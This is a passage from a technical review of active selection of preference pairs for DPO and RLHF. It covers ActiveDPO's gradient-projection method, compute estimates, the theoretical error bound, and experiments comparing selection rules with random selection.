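3. It builds the matrix V by adding up x xᵀ over all pairs labelled in earlier rounds, with gradients from the current model.
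4. It selects the pair with the largest √(xᵀV⁻¹x).
5. It adds the selected pair's x xᵀ to V and returns to step 4, until it has 50 pairs.
6. Annotators label the 50 pairs, and DPO trains the model on them.

V records the directions that labelled pairs have already covered, and V⁻¹ gives those directions less weight. Step 5 keeps the batch varied, since the 50 highest-scoring pairs could otherwise all be close copies of one another. The step can run before any annotator has answered, because V contains gradients but no outcomes.

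This is the greedy D-optimal method with gradients as features, but without the factor p(1 − p). *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives a practical reason for omitting that factor. Without the probabilities, a program can update the matrix and its inverse with little computation as each comparison arrives, which is not possible when the matrix contains them.

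Because of this omission, a comparison with an obvious winner scores as highly as a close one if x is the same. The gradient x gives the direction of the change that training on a pair would produce, up to a sign that depends on the winner. Lin and colleagues argue that it gives the size too, but the size also depends on how surprising the label is, since the gradient of the DPO loss is x multiplied by the probability that the model gave to the losing response.

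The definition of V also needs changing, because a matrix with 8,192 rows has no inverse until it contains at least 8,192 independent comparisons. At 50 comparisons a round, that would take 164 rounds. The formal version in the appendix adds a constant to the diagonal, as Shen and colleagues do, and a working program needs something similar. At the first selection, V contains only that constant on its diagonal, so the rule picks the pair with the longest x. For gradients of length one, that is the pair whose gradients point in the most different directions.

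### LoRA gradients and random projection

The full gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model has seven billion entries, and V would have the square of that number. Lin and colleagues shorten the gradient in two steps, first by computing it only for the weights that LoRA adds to the model, whose number is equal to 1% to 2% of the original number of weights. With 100 million LoRA weights and four bytes per entry, one gradient takes up 400 megabytes, and the gradients of a round's 3,000 responses take up 1.2 terabytes. V would still have 10¹⁶ entries.

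They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a vector of 8,192 numbers. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma justifies this gradient projection. *GraSS* (2025) states that a suitable random matrix preserves the distances between n vectors to within a factor of 1 ± ε, with high probability, if d, the number of entries in each new vector, is at least on the order of (log n)/ε². This minimum does not depend on the original number of entries, so a vector with a hundred million entries can shrink to the same d as one with a hundred thousand. The projection also approximately preserves inner products, because they can be calculated from lengths and distances.

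For example, the vectors a = (1, 2, 0, 1) and b = (2, 1, 1, 0) have inner product 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4. To shorten each vector to two entries, we draw two rows of random signs, say (+, +, −, +) and (+, −, +, +), and add up the vector's entries once with each row's signs.

| | Signs + + − + | Signs + − + + |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 + 2 − 0 + 1 = 4 | 1 − 2 + 0 + 1 = 0 |
| b | 2 + 1 − 1 + 0 = 2 | 2 − 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
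| Product | 8 | 0 |

The two products average to 4, the original inner product, although each row alone was off by 4, in opposite directions. When an entry of a is multiplied by the matching entry of b, the same random sign appears twice and cancels. All the other products keep a random sign and average out to zero. The exact match here was luck. The same averaging estimates the squared length of a as (16 + 0)/2 = 8, but the true value is 6.

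The error shrinks as the number of rows, d, grows. For two unit vectors in roughly unrelated directions, the typical error in the inner product is 1/√d, or about 0.03 at 1,024 rows and 0.01 at 8,192. This accuracy is usually enough for ActiveDPO, because its scores depend on the gradients only through their inner products once V has a constant on its diagonal.

After projection, 3,000 gradients take up 98 megabytes at four bytes per number, and V takes up 268 megabytes. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used the same projection to choose examples for instruction tuning, in which a model learns from finished answers. Storing gradients for about 270,000 examples, at four stages of training and 8,192 numbers each, took 17.7 gigabytes, which confirms this kind of estimate at two bytes per number.

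### Operation counts and GPU time

Lin and colleagues compare how much computation one round takes under four selection methods. In their table, n is the number of candidates, k the number of LoRA weights, d the projected length and B the number of pairs selected. O notation shows how the computation grows and leaves out constant factors. APLP is Muldrew and colleagues' rule. APO is an earlier method that assumes a linear reward and takes its features from a separate reward model.

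| Method | Selection cost | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| Random | O(1) | None |
| APO | O(nk + k²B) | O(nk) |
| APLP | O(n) forward passes | O(n) |
| ActiveDPO | O(nkd + nd² + d³) | O(nd) |

In the last row, nkd is the term for projection, nd² for scoring candidates and d³ for inverting V. With 3,000 candidates and 100 million LoRA weights, nkd is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵, thousands of times the sum of the other two terms. But Lin and colleagues say that in practice the forward and backward passes take most of the time, and that projection is relatively fast because GPUs multiply matrices efficiently.

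Projecting a gradient does take less computing than calculating it, as the paper says, but mainly because projection needs fewer operations, rather than because GPUs multiply matrices quickly. The paper's analysis treats the computing needed for a gradient as proportional to k, the number of LoRA weights. But a GPU has to run each response forwards and then backwards through the whole model, including the seven billion frozen weights. This takes about 4 × parameters × tokens operations, or 1.4 × 10¹³ per response. Projection takes 2kd, or 1.6 × 10¹², about a ninth as much. The O notation leaves out the work of the two passes because it treats the size of the frozen model and the length of the response as constants.

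An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The times below are based on the assumption that it reaches 40% of this speed for gradients and projection, but only 10% for generation. The figure for generation is lower because a model produces its response one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory.

| Step | Operations per response | Operations per round | H100-seconds per round |
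|---|---|---|---|
| Generating 3,000 responses | 7 × 10¹² | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 210 |
| LoRA gradients | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 105 |
| Projection | 1.6 × 10¹² | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 12 |
| Inverting V and scoring 3,000 pairs | – | 1.5 × 10¹² | Under 1 |

The total is about 330 GPU-seconds a round, or 0.11 for each candidate and 6.5 for each label. Scoring alone takes 2.3 GPU-seconds per label. Training on the 50 labelled pairs for four epochs, as in the experiments, takes 400 response gradients. Scoring takes 7.5 times as many.

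Xia and colleagues' measured times suggest that these estimates are about right. Computing gradient features for about 270,000 examples at four stages of training took them 48 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia GPU. That is 0.16 seconds per gradient, presumably for Llama 2 7B. An H100 is about three times as fast at peak, which would reduce the time to 0.05 seconds, compared with the estimated 0.04 seconds for gradient and projection together. If their examples were much shorter than 500 tokens, the estimate is too optimistic. Selecting the data from the stored gradients took less than a minute.

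Forward-pass methods save fewer operations than Lin and colleagues' table suggests. Unless the developer has kept the probabilities from generation, the reward margin needs two forward passes, which take as many operations as one LoRA gradient. A last-layer method needs one forward pass, which takes half as many. However, a gradient requires more memory, and programs often compute gradients one response at a time, which uses a GPU less efficiently. Measured times can also be much longer than operation counts imply. A cycle of selection and training with Oh and colleagues' entropy and margin rule took about 20 times as long as one with random selection.

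Several details of the setting change the balance.

Projection takes more operations than computing the gradient when texts are shorter than about 60 tokens. This threshold is the same for models of any size, as long as LoRA adds the same share of weights. Without LoRA, projecting a full gradient of seven billion entries would take 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, more than five times as many as computing the gradient. This probably explains why *TRAK* (2023), a method for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, lists projection among the operations that take the most computing.

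The random matrix is also too large to store. In an example from *TRAK*, the matrix for a model with 300 million weights and a projected length of 1,024 would take up more than a terabyte. The program therefore generates the matrix in blocks as it multiplies. According to *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024), the running time of this approach rises substantially with the projected length, while that of two more structured projections stays constant. *Traceprop* (2026) replaces the large matrix with two small ones for each part of the network, so it can cover every layer. These techniques matter for full gradients, but with LoRA and 500-token responses, even a projection that required no computation would cut the operations for scoring by only a tenth.

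Generating more responses per prompt reduces the computation needed per pair. The projection of a difference equals the difference of the projections, so a program needs only one gradient per response and can get each pair's projection by subtraction. Three responses form three pairs, so each pair requires, on average, generating one response and computing one gradient. Sixteen responses, the number used in the DeepMind experiment, form 120 pairs, which reduces the computation per pair to about an eighth of that. However, pairs that share responses carry overlapping information, so 120 pairs from one prompt are less useful than 120 from different prompts.

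The computing required also rises as labels accumulate, because step 3 recomputes the gradients of all previously labelled pairs with the current model. This adds 1,000 gradients to the usual 3,000 after ten rounds and doubles the total after thirty.

A developer could also score candidates with a smaller model than the one under training. Xia and colleagues found that this works for instruction tuning. When they trained Llama 2 13B on data selected with gradients from Llama 2 7B, it did better on two of three benchmarks than with data selected with its own gradients, and slightly worse on the third. With a one-billion-parameter scorer, computing the gradients in the example above would take a seventh of the operations. Generation would still need the larger model, so the total GPU time would fall by only about 30%.

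Lin and colleagues argue that different models need different data, so a separate model should not be used for scoring. To show this, they fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2B on separate clusters of examples, then trained each with DPO on three separate clusters of preference data. One cluster gave the best result for one copy and the worst win rate for the other. But the copies differed in prior training, and the clusters probably differed in topic, so the experiment does not show whether a small model with the same training history as the large one would select worse pairs.

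### Projected length, normalisation and response length

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with projected vectors of different lengths. Shorter vectors led to worse models, and lengths above 8,192 brought no gain. Xia and colleagues tried lengths of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 in their method. Every length beat random selection, and results improved as the vectors grew. With LoRA there is little reason to go below 8,192, because projection is already a small part of the computing.

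Lin and colleagues also ran ActiveDPO without scaling the gradients to length one. Scaling consistently improved Gemma 2B's results on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. It made only a marginal difference on a dataset of Reddit summaries, and they attribute this to the summaries' more uniform length.

The paper gives two opposite explanations of why scaling helps. Its description of the method cites Xia and colleagues' finding that longer texts produce smaller gradients, and concludes that without scaling the rule would favour short responses. Its discussion of the results says that longer responses tend to produce larger gradients and that the rule would favour long ones.

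Xia and colleagues' finding holds for the loss they used, which is averaged over the tokens of a response. Averaging many token gradients that point in different directions gives a smaller gradient than averaging a few. The implicit reward in DPO is instead a sum over tokens. If the token gradients were equally large and pointed in unrelated directions, a response four times as long would have an averaged gradient half as large but a summed gradient twice as large.

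Research on DPO itself supports this. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) derives the DPO gradient as a sum over tokens, in which a much longer response contributes more. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, replaces the sum with an average for this reason. Lin and colleagues' formula also uses a sum, so it fits the explanation in their results but not the one in their method section, unless their program takes an average instead.

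Scaling removes the effect in either direction, so the experiment on WebGPT is valid whichever explanation is right. Scaling applies only to selection and does not change the DPO training loss. Correcting for length in the training loss is riskier. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), this correction significantly lowered results on two benchmarks.

### The error bound and its assumptions

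In Lin and colleagues' experiments, ActiveDPO generally earned higher rewards than random selection for the same number of labels. They also claim a theoretical reason to expect this. Their main proposition concerns the error in the estimated gap between the rewards of two responses. With high probability,

error ≤ ν · √(xᵀV⁻¹x) + ε,

where ν is a multiplier that does not depend on the pair and ε is a remainder that shrinks as the network gets wider. A pair with a high score is one for which the bound allows a large error. The actual error may still be small, so the proposition makes the rule reasonable without showing that it finds the pairs on which the model is most mistaken.

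The proof uses neural tangent kernel theory, which describes extremely wide networks. Training changes each weight in such a network so little that the gradients stay almost constant. The network then behaves like a linear model with its gradients as features, so the reasoning behind D-optimal design still applies. Lin and colleagues prove the proposition for fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, but language models are transformers, which have a different structure.

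To extend the result, Lin and colleagues would need two facts about very wide transformers. The first is that the kernel stays constant during training, which earlier work has established. The second is that the trained network's predictions converge to the Gaussian process defined by the kernel, a well-understood statistical model. Nobody has proved this in general. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their appendix, point to experiments in which wide networks behave this way, and leave the proof to future work.

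Even for the networks that the proof covers, the remainder is a problem at realistic sizes. Part of ε is

C · m^(−1/6) · √(log m) · L³ · (t/λ)^(4/3),

where m is the width, L the number of layers, t the round, λ the strength of a regularising term and C an unspecified constant. Halving m^(−1/6) takes a network 64 times as wide. With the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, and with C, t and λ all equal to 1, this part comes to more than 20,000. The proof assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no gap can exceed 2. Unless C is tiny, the bound says nothing about a network of that size.

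Gradients also seem to change in practice. Xia and colleagues selected better data using gradients from four stages of training than from one, with the average benchmark score rising from 47.8 to 49.3, and they suspect that gradients change substantially early in instruction tuning. Using gradients from a pretrained model that had not yet trained on any of the data gave a score of 46.2, barely better than the 46.0 from random selection. ActiveDPO itself recomputes the gradients of every labelled pair in each round, which would be unnecessary if they stayed the same.

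## Experiments in which selection saves labels

The error bound behind ActiveDPO is too loose to apply to a language model of realistic size, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments. In almost all the experiments that report a saving, a reward model replaces the human annotators. This lets researchers obtain hundreds of thousands of labels for the price of the computing, but it also limits how far the results apply to a developer who pays people for labels.

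### ActiveDPO on summaries and long answers

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. The models summarised Reddit posts from the TLDR dataset and wrote long answers to questions from WebGPT. The team first fine-tuned each model for one epoch on each dataset's example answers. In each round of selection that followed, they chose 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs for labelling. Two public reward models, one per dataset, labelled the chosen pairs, because the datasets' human judgements don't cover the new responses that the models generate in every round.

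The baselines were random selection, Muldrew and colleagues' margin rule (APLP) and the linear-reward method APO. All used the same training and labelling procedure, except that APO, according to a footnote, kept its original responses instead of generating new ones as the model improved. This may partly explain APO's uneven results, so the comparison with random selection is more informative.

To measure quality, Lin and colleagues generated several responses to each of 100 prompts and averaged the scores that the reward model gave them. ActiveDPO earned higher average rewards than the other methods across the models and datasets. APLP did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues also compare the trained models with the initial ones by win rate, and they claim a general lead for ActiveDPO only in the last few rounds.

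The paper does not state how many more labels random selection would have needed to catch up, so these results do not give a value for g.

Lin and colleagues expect all selection methods to perform similarly on very noisy data, and they find that the differences also tend to be smaller on larger models. They use the effect of model size to explain why ActiveDPO finished level with the other methods in one case. A tie at the end does not prove that g has fallen to 1, because one curve can rise much earlier than another and still flatten at the same level. But human labels are noisy, and commercial models are far larger than seven billion parameters, so both caveats apply to the developers who spend the most on labels.

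The paper twice justifies the extra computing by saying that the cost of annotation "typically far exceeds" it, but gives no label price or running time. The only related detail is the hardware, a server with eight L40 GPUs. The claim is very likely true for human labels. At the middle prices, a label costs the same as 35 minutes of H100 time, while ActiveDPO needs about 6.5 GPU-seconds per label, estimated from its operation counts.

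### Ensembles and the 2024 experiment

An ensemble consists of several small networks, called heads, that start from different random weights and train on the same labels. Their predictions converge for the kinds of response that the labels cover and still differ for the rest. This helps to distinguish two equally good answers, whose label would be random, from a pair that the reward model has had too few labels to separate.

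The following example has four heads and two invented pairs. Each entry is the predicted probability that the first response wins.

| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good answers, much like earlier pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two answers unlike any earlier pair | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

A rule that looks only at the mean ranks the pairs equally. A rule that looks at the variance selects the second.

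*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* tested this idea at Google DeepMind in 2024. For each prompt, the small language model Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and an exploration rule chose two of them for labelling. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the annotator. After every 32 labels, the researchers updated a separate reward model, whose most elaborate version was an ensemble of ten heads. They never trained Gemini Nano itself. At test time, it generated 100 responses and returned the one the learned reward model scored highest.

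The experiment compared four rules:

- Passive exploration takes two responses straight from the language model, which is random selection.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high predicted reward and uses no ensemble.
- Infomax selects the pair with the largest variance across the heads.
- Double Thompson sampling draws a head at random and takes its favourite response, then draws again until it has a different favourite to set against the first.

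Double Thompson sampling did best in results averaged over five runs. It needed only about 3,000 labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Both rules used the same update schedule, so this tenfold saving is close to a true g, although the ensemble may account for some of it. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that it uses labels to refine the scores of responses that earlier labels had already shown to be poor.

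A g of 10 is surprisingly high for labels this noisy. When the simulator labelled the same pair twice, the two labels agreed with an average probability of only 0.62. Even a perfect predictor could match at most about 75% of its labels, so the error rate E is at least 25%. At that error rate, Mussmann and Liang's formula for logistic regression would put g at no more than about 2. The gap probably arises because their formula concerns accuracy on ordinary cases, whereas the DeepMind test depends on finding the best of 100 responses. Double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels on responses that might be the best, while passive exploration mostly compares middling responses with each other.

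Selection used fewer labels but more computing. It generates 100 responses per label, so 3,000 labels require 300,000 responses. Passive exploration generates two per label, so its 30,000 labels require 60,000 responses.

### Offline and online training at scale

In their 2026 experiment, Asghari and colleagues also trained the language model, a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. They used 200,000 prompts from an internal collection that covers writing, coding, mathematics and many other topics, and set aside 1,000 more for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the annotator. It scored both responses, converted the difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and used that probability to pick the winner at random.

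The comparison involves four algorithms, whose models have about the same number of parameters.

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | Updates | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The original model | After all labels are in | Two random responses |
| Periodic RLHF | The most recently retrained model | Every 25,600 labels, starting afresh | Two random responses |
| Online RLHF | The current model | Every 64 labels | Two of sixteen, at random |
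| Information-directed exploration | The current model | Every 64 labels | The two of sixteen with the largest ensemble variance |

An inherent weakness of offline RLHF is that all its labels compare responses from the original model. As training improves the model, the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like the labelled ones. In online RLHF, the labelled responses improve along with the model.

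The performance of earlier online algorithms collapsed after a certain number of batches. The training rule changes the probability of each response in proportion to p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response is better than the other one. If p is 0.6 for one response, this value is +0.1 for that response and −0.1 for the other. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to both values, which they call an affirmative nudge. A constant of 0.02, for example, would change them to +0.12 and −0.08. The nudge prevented the collapse, and alternatives such as a lower learning rate or a return to an earlier checkpoint gave worse results.

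They also tried updating the language model directly from labels, without a reward model. This improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with their online algorithm. They cite ActiveDPO as an example of earlier work of this type but do not report testing it. If their finding extends to ActiveDPO, a developer who uses it may need fewer labels than with random selection but still more than with an online algorithm that has a reward model.

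Information-directed exploration adds 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model. In each pair, one network trains on the labels and the other keeps its random starting weights. The fixed networks keep the pairs' predictions different from one another on responses unlike any the annotator has judged. The additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. The selection rule is infomax, which performed comparatively poorly in 2024. A plausible reason it performs better here is that the language model now improves during training, so poor responses become rarer among the sixteen and the rule wastes fewer labels on them.

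### Separating online updating from the choice of pairs

Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF with less than a tenth of the labels, fewer than 20,000 instead of 200,000. That gain is the product of two ratios, measured at the same win rate:

offline labels / exploration labels = (offline labels / online labels) × (online labels / exploration labels).

The first factor on the right is the gain from online training, and the second is g. The last two algorithms are nearly identical apart from that choice. The one with the ensemble also has a larger head for its main reward estimate, but Asghari and colleagues report that a larger head did not help the other algorithms.

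The paper plots win-rate curves for all four algorithms but gives a ratio only between the first and last. It concludes that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains, without giving a figure for either. A total gain of 10 could come from a factor of 5 for online training and a g of 2, or from a factor of 2 and a g of 5. The periodic RLHF results can't separate the two effects at 20,000 labels, because that algorithm doesn't complete its first cycle until 25,600.

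The paper doesn't report how much computing the experiment used either, and its description is deliberately too brief to reproduce the work, but it gives enough detail for a rough count of the responses generated. For each label, the online algorithms generate sixteen responses to the labelled prompt and sixteen to another prompt that they use only for training. Offline RLHF generates two responses for labelling and two for training. The online total is therefore 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels, and the offline total is 800,000 for 200,000 labels. The tenfold saving in labels seems to have required no extra generation in this experiment.

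Choosing pairs adds little computation once a developer has adopted online training. Online RLHF already generates the sixteen responses, so selection adds only one pass of the reward model over them and the computation for the small networks. For responses of 500 tokens, that pass takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.36 H100-seconds per label at the 40% of peak speed assumed for ActiveDPO. Even a small g would be worth having for this developer, whereas one who switches from offline training has to rebuild the whole procedure.

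### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would do as well with one million labels as offline RLHF with one billion. To obtain this figure, they fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b).

At n = a the win rate is 50%, so the trained model is level with the original. Ten times as many labels divide the share of losses by 10^b, so losses shrink faster when b is larger.

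Two algorithms reach the same win rate when (n/a)^(−b) is the same for both. Solving for the number of offline labels gives

n_off = a_off · (n_exp / a_exp)^(b_exp / b_off),

where "exp" marks information-directed exploration. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale. It grows only if exploration has the larger exponent.

The paper does not print the fitted exponents, but its two headline comparisons imply their ratio. From the first comparison to the second, exploration goes from 20,000 labels to a million (a factor of 50), and offline RLHF goes from 200,000 to a billion (a factor of 5,000). The ratio is therefore log 5,000 / log 50, or about 2.2. Each doubling of the labels for exploration would multiply the labels needed for offline RLHF by about 4.5.

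The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. The next table shows the projected gain at one million labels, starting from a gain of 10 at 20,000 labels.

| b_exp / b_off | Gain at one million labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3,500 |

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the billion labels are 5,000 times as many as the offline data contained. Small errors in the fitted exponents would greatly change an estimate extrapolated that far.

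The shape of the curve is also doubtful. It rises towards a win rate of 100%, but on some prompts the original model's answer must already be about as good as any answer can be, so the best possible result is a tie. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, the win rate could never exceed 95%. The curves in the 2024 experiment did flatten, which the researchers attributed to the limited capacity of their reward models. The gain stops growing if exploration levels off first. If offline RLHF does, no number of labels can bring it up to exploration's win rate, and the ratio becomes infinite even though exploration hasn't improved.

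A flat offline curve inflates the ratio in the same way well before that point, because a modest lead in win rate then corresponds to a very large number of labels. Neither the tenfold nor the thousandfold figure is a value of g.

### Other estimates of the saving

Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active exploration achieved gains of 2 to 5 times, on a much narrower set of prompts. They list the 2024 experiment among that work, although its tenfold saving is above that range. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* reports savings equivalent to a g of 1.5 to 3.1, around the lower end of the range.

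In 2025, Shen and colleagues compared selection methods more broadly, but they did not report how many labels the methods saved. They tested eight methods on Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and a public reward model labelled the pairs. The language models supplied fixed embeddings, and only a small reward network was trained on the labels. In each round, a method chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from up to 20,000 candidates.

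D-optimal design on last-layer features gave the best results, both in ranking 500 responses to each test prompt and in picking the best of them. It was also more stable over five runs than the other methods, whose results varied widely. A version that accounts for earlier labels did equally well. Both worked better with small batches and frequent retraining, which takes only a few minutes for 10,000 labels because the network is small. The team did not train a language model with the resulting rewards, so it is unknown how much of the advantage would remain after that step.

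A third approach changes which responses the language model writes instead of choosing among finished ones. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, which adds a bonus to the DPO training objective for responses whose features earlier comparisons have covered poorly. DEPO measures coverage with √(xᵀV⁻¹x), as ActiveDPO does, but takes x from the model's last-layer features, reduced to 512 numbers. The paper compares DEPO with ordinary online DPO over three rounds, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The figures below are win rates against the starting model, in per cent, as judged by the reward model that supplied the labels.

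| Test prompts | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | Online DPO | 62.4 | 66.6 | 72.5 |
| | DEPO | 62.6 | 68.9 | 74.1 |
| General, from AlpacaEval | Online DPO | 78.1 | 87.1 | 91.2 |
| | DEPO | 80.2 | 89.5 | 92.8 |

These numbers give an estimate of g, assuming that every round used the same number of labels and that the win rate rises evenly within a round. On the first set of prompts, DEPO reaches 68.9% after two rounds and online DPO would reach it after about 2.4, so g is 1.2. The same calculation on the AlpacaEval prompts gives 1.3. Starting instead from online DPO's final win rates gives 1.1 and 1.2. The reported spread of each result is 0.4 to 0.7 points, so the lowest of these values may be partly due to chance.

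DEPO's g of 1.2 is much lower than a g of 10, but DEPO also needs far less computing. It sends every pair it generates for labelling, so r is 1, and its bonus uses features obtained in one forward pass. The 2024 experiment generated 100 responses for each label. The label saving alone therefore doesn't show which of these methods is the better choice.

### What a simulated annotator can show

At the middle label price, 200,000 human labels would cost $410,000. Few researchers could pay for one such run, let alone the repeated runs needed to compare several algorithms. A simulator makes these comparisons possible, and it keeps them fair because every method gets its labels from the same annotator. It also provides exact preference probabilities, so the measured win rates contain no noise from a judge's random choices. The experiments therefore give good evidence that some selection rules let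 a model learn a fixed set of preferences from fewer labels than random selection does.

It is less certain that people have those preferences. In 2024 the simulator agreed with about 75% of held-out human labels. The disagreement comes partly from noise in the human labels and partly from error in the simulator. In the main tests by Lin, Asghari, Shen and their colleagues, the reward model that supplies the labels also grades the result, so learning the simulator's mistakes raises a model's score. An efficient selection method might also make the model learn those mistakes faster.

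Zhang and colleagues partly address this by testing on benchmarks that do not use the labelling model as a judge. DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 36.1 for online DPO, a larger lead than on their own tests. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the difference was within the noise. In a separate experiment on programming problems, they replaced the simulator with test cases and preferred whichever of two programs passed more. DEPO then solved 62.5% of the easy problems and 18.8% of the medium ones, compared with 57.6% and 14.5% for online DPO. This is better evidence that the method improves real answers, but labels from test cases involve no annotators, so needing fewer of them saves no wages.

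Another difficulty is that DeepMind's simulators choose winners according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward models also fit. Once an ensemble has learned the scores, only random noise remains, of exactly the kind the formula assumes. Asghari and colleagues point out that their simulator is much larger than the model in training, which makes its preferences more complex than that model can represent. This makes the scores harder to learn, as human preferences presumably are, but the noise still follows the formula, whereas human disagreement may not.

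Simulated labels also arrive immediately. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels make 313 batches, and the algorithm needs the answers to each batch before it can choose the next. With a vendor that delivers weekly, this would take six years. With 64 annotators on call who each answer within five minutes, it would take about 26 hours, provided that they are also paid for time spent waiting. The small batches that Shen and colleagues prefer would cause the same delays. A developer could use larger batches but would lose part of the saving in labels.

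People may take longer over close comparisons, which would raise the price of those labels. None of these experiments could detect this, because their labels came from a reward model, which does not take longer over close ones.

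## Experiments in which selection does not repay its computing

A selection method that saves no labels is not worth its computing, however little it uses. Oh and colleagues found such a case in online DPO, where random selection beat a published selection method in most of their comparisons. The rule they criticised is not the one the ActiveDPO team defended, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Selection can also fail when the labels already exist, because it can then save only training computation, and scoring the candidates may use more than it saves.

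### Random selection in online DPO

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models learned harmlessness and helpfulness on prompts from Anthropic's datasets, and instruction following on UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with several answers each. After one epoch of fine-tuning on good answers, each model went through 625 steps of online DPO on batches of 64 pairs. Each pair was used in four updates, so a run needed about 10,000 labels.

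Models rather than people provided the labels. The labeller was DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; the much stronger Skywork-Reward-V2; Beaver, which specialises in safety; or one of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. In each setting, the labeller also judged the trained model's win rate against its pre-DPO version. The experiments selected data with Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which takes the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest reward margin.

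The table gives a sample of the win rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Task | Judge | Model | Random selection | Entropy and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 |
| | Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6 ± 2.9 | 72.7 ± 1.0 |
| | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 ± 2.7 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
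| | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3 ± 1.3 | 64.3 ± 2.3 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 |
| | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 77.3 ± 3.5 | 62.1 ± 1.2 |

The paper reports 27 such comparisons. Random selection had the higher average in 17 and the selection rule in 10. In four of those 10, the lead was two points or less. In five of the other six, random selection's win rate had a standard deviation of about 20 points or more, which means at least one of its three runs went badly wrong.

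The selection rule did worst on Qwen2.5-7B. With GPT-5 and its two smaller versions as judges, selection ended at 49.0%, 51.6% and 49.1%, so training on about 10,000 selected labels left the model's performance roughly unchanged. Random selection reached 54.7%, 58.1% and 53.4%.

Comparisons at a fixed number of labels do not give g directly, but they can show whether it is above or below 1. If random selection finishes well ahead, it must have reached the rule's final win rate with fewer labels, so g is below 1 at that win rate.

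One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them also took 20.2 times as long with the rule as with random selection (180.93 seconds against 8.95 on an H200), because the rule had to generate and score a pool of candidates. If each cycle labels one batch of 64 pairs, a whole run takes nearly eight hours instead of 23 minutes.

However, the difference is only 2.7 seconds of GPU time per label. The factor of 20 excludes the price of the labels, so it would matter little to a developer who pays people to judge pairs. The win rates are a stronger objection to the rule than the extra computing.

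### Runs that collapsed

Oh and colleagues also tested the trained models on seven standard benchmarks to check whether raising the win rate had reduced general ability. The one clear result in favour of active selection came from these tests. When Gemma-2B learned harmlessness from Beaver, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.55 points with random selection (standard deviation 15.90) and rose by 0.06 points with active selection (standard deviation 0.36).

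A spread that large over only three runs suggests that one of them collapsed. The figures fit a loss of about 28 points in one run and almost none in the other two. The paper describes such a collapse with the same model and judge. The average answer shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps, and by step 500 the model was producing only empty answers, even as its win rate rose above 70%. Beaver apparently rated empty answers as safer than real ones. After training with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

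The paper suggests that selection may reduce variance in such fragile settings, even if it does not save labels. This is possible, but the evidence is weak, because three runs would all avoid collapse about 30% of the time even if each had a one-in-three chance of collapsing.

The protection is also absent on the instruction-following task, where active selection lost more than nine points on average in three settings, each with a standard deviation of 14 points or more. Across all 27 settings, random selection shows this pattern in six and active selection in three, a difference that chance could easily explain.

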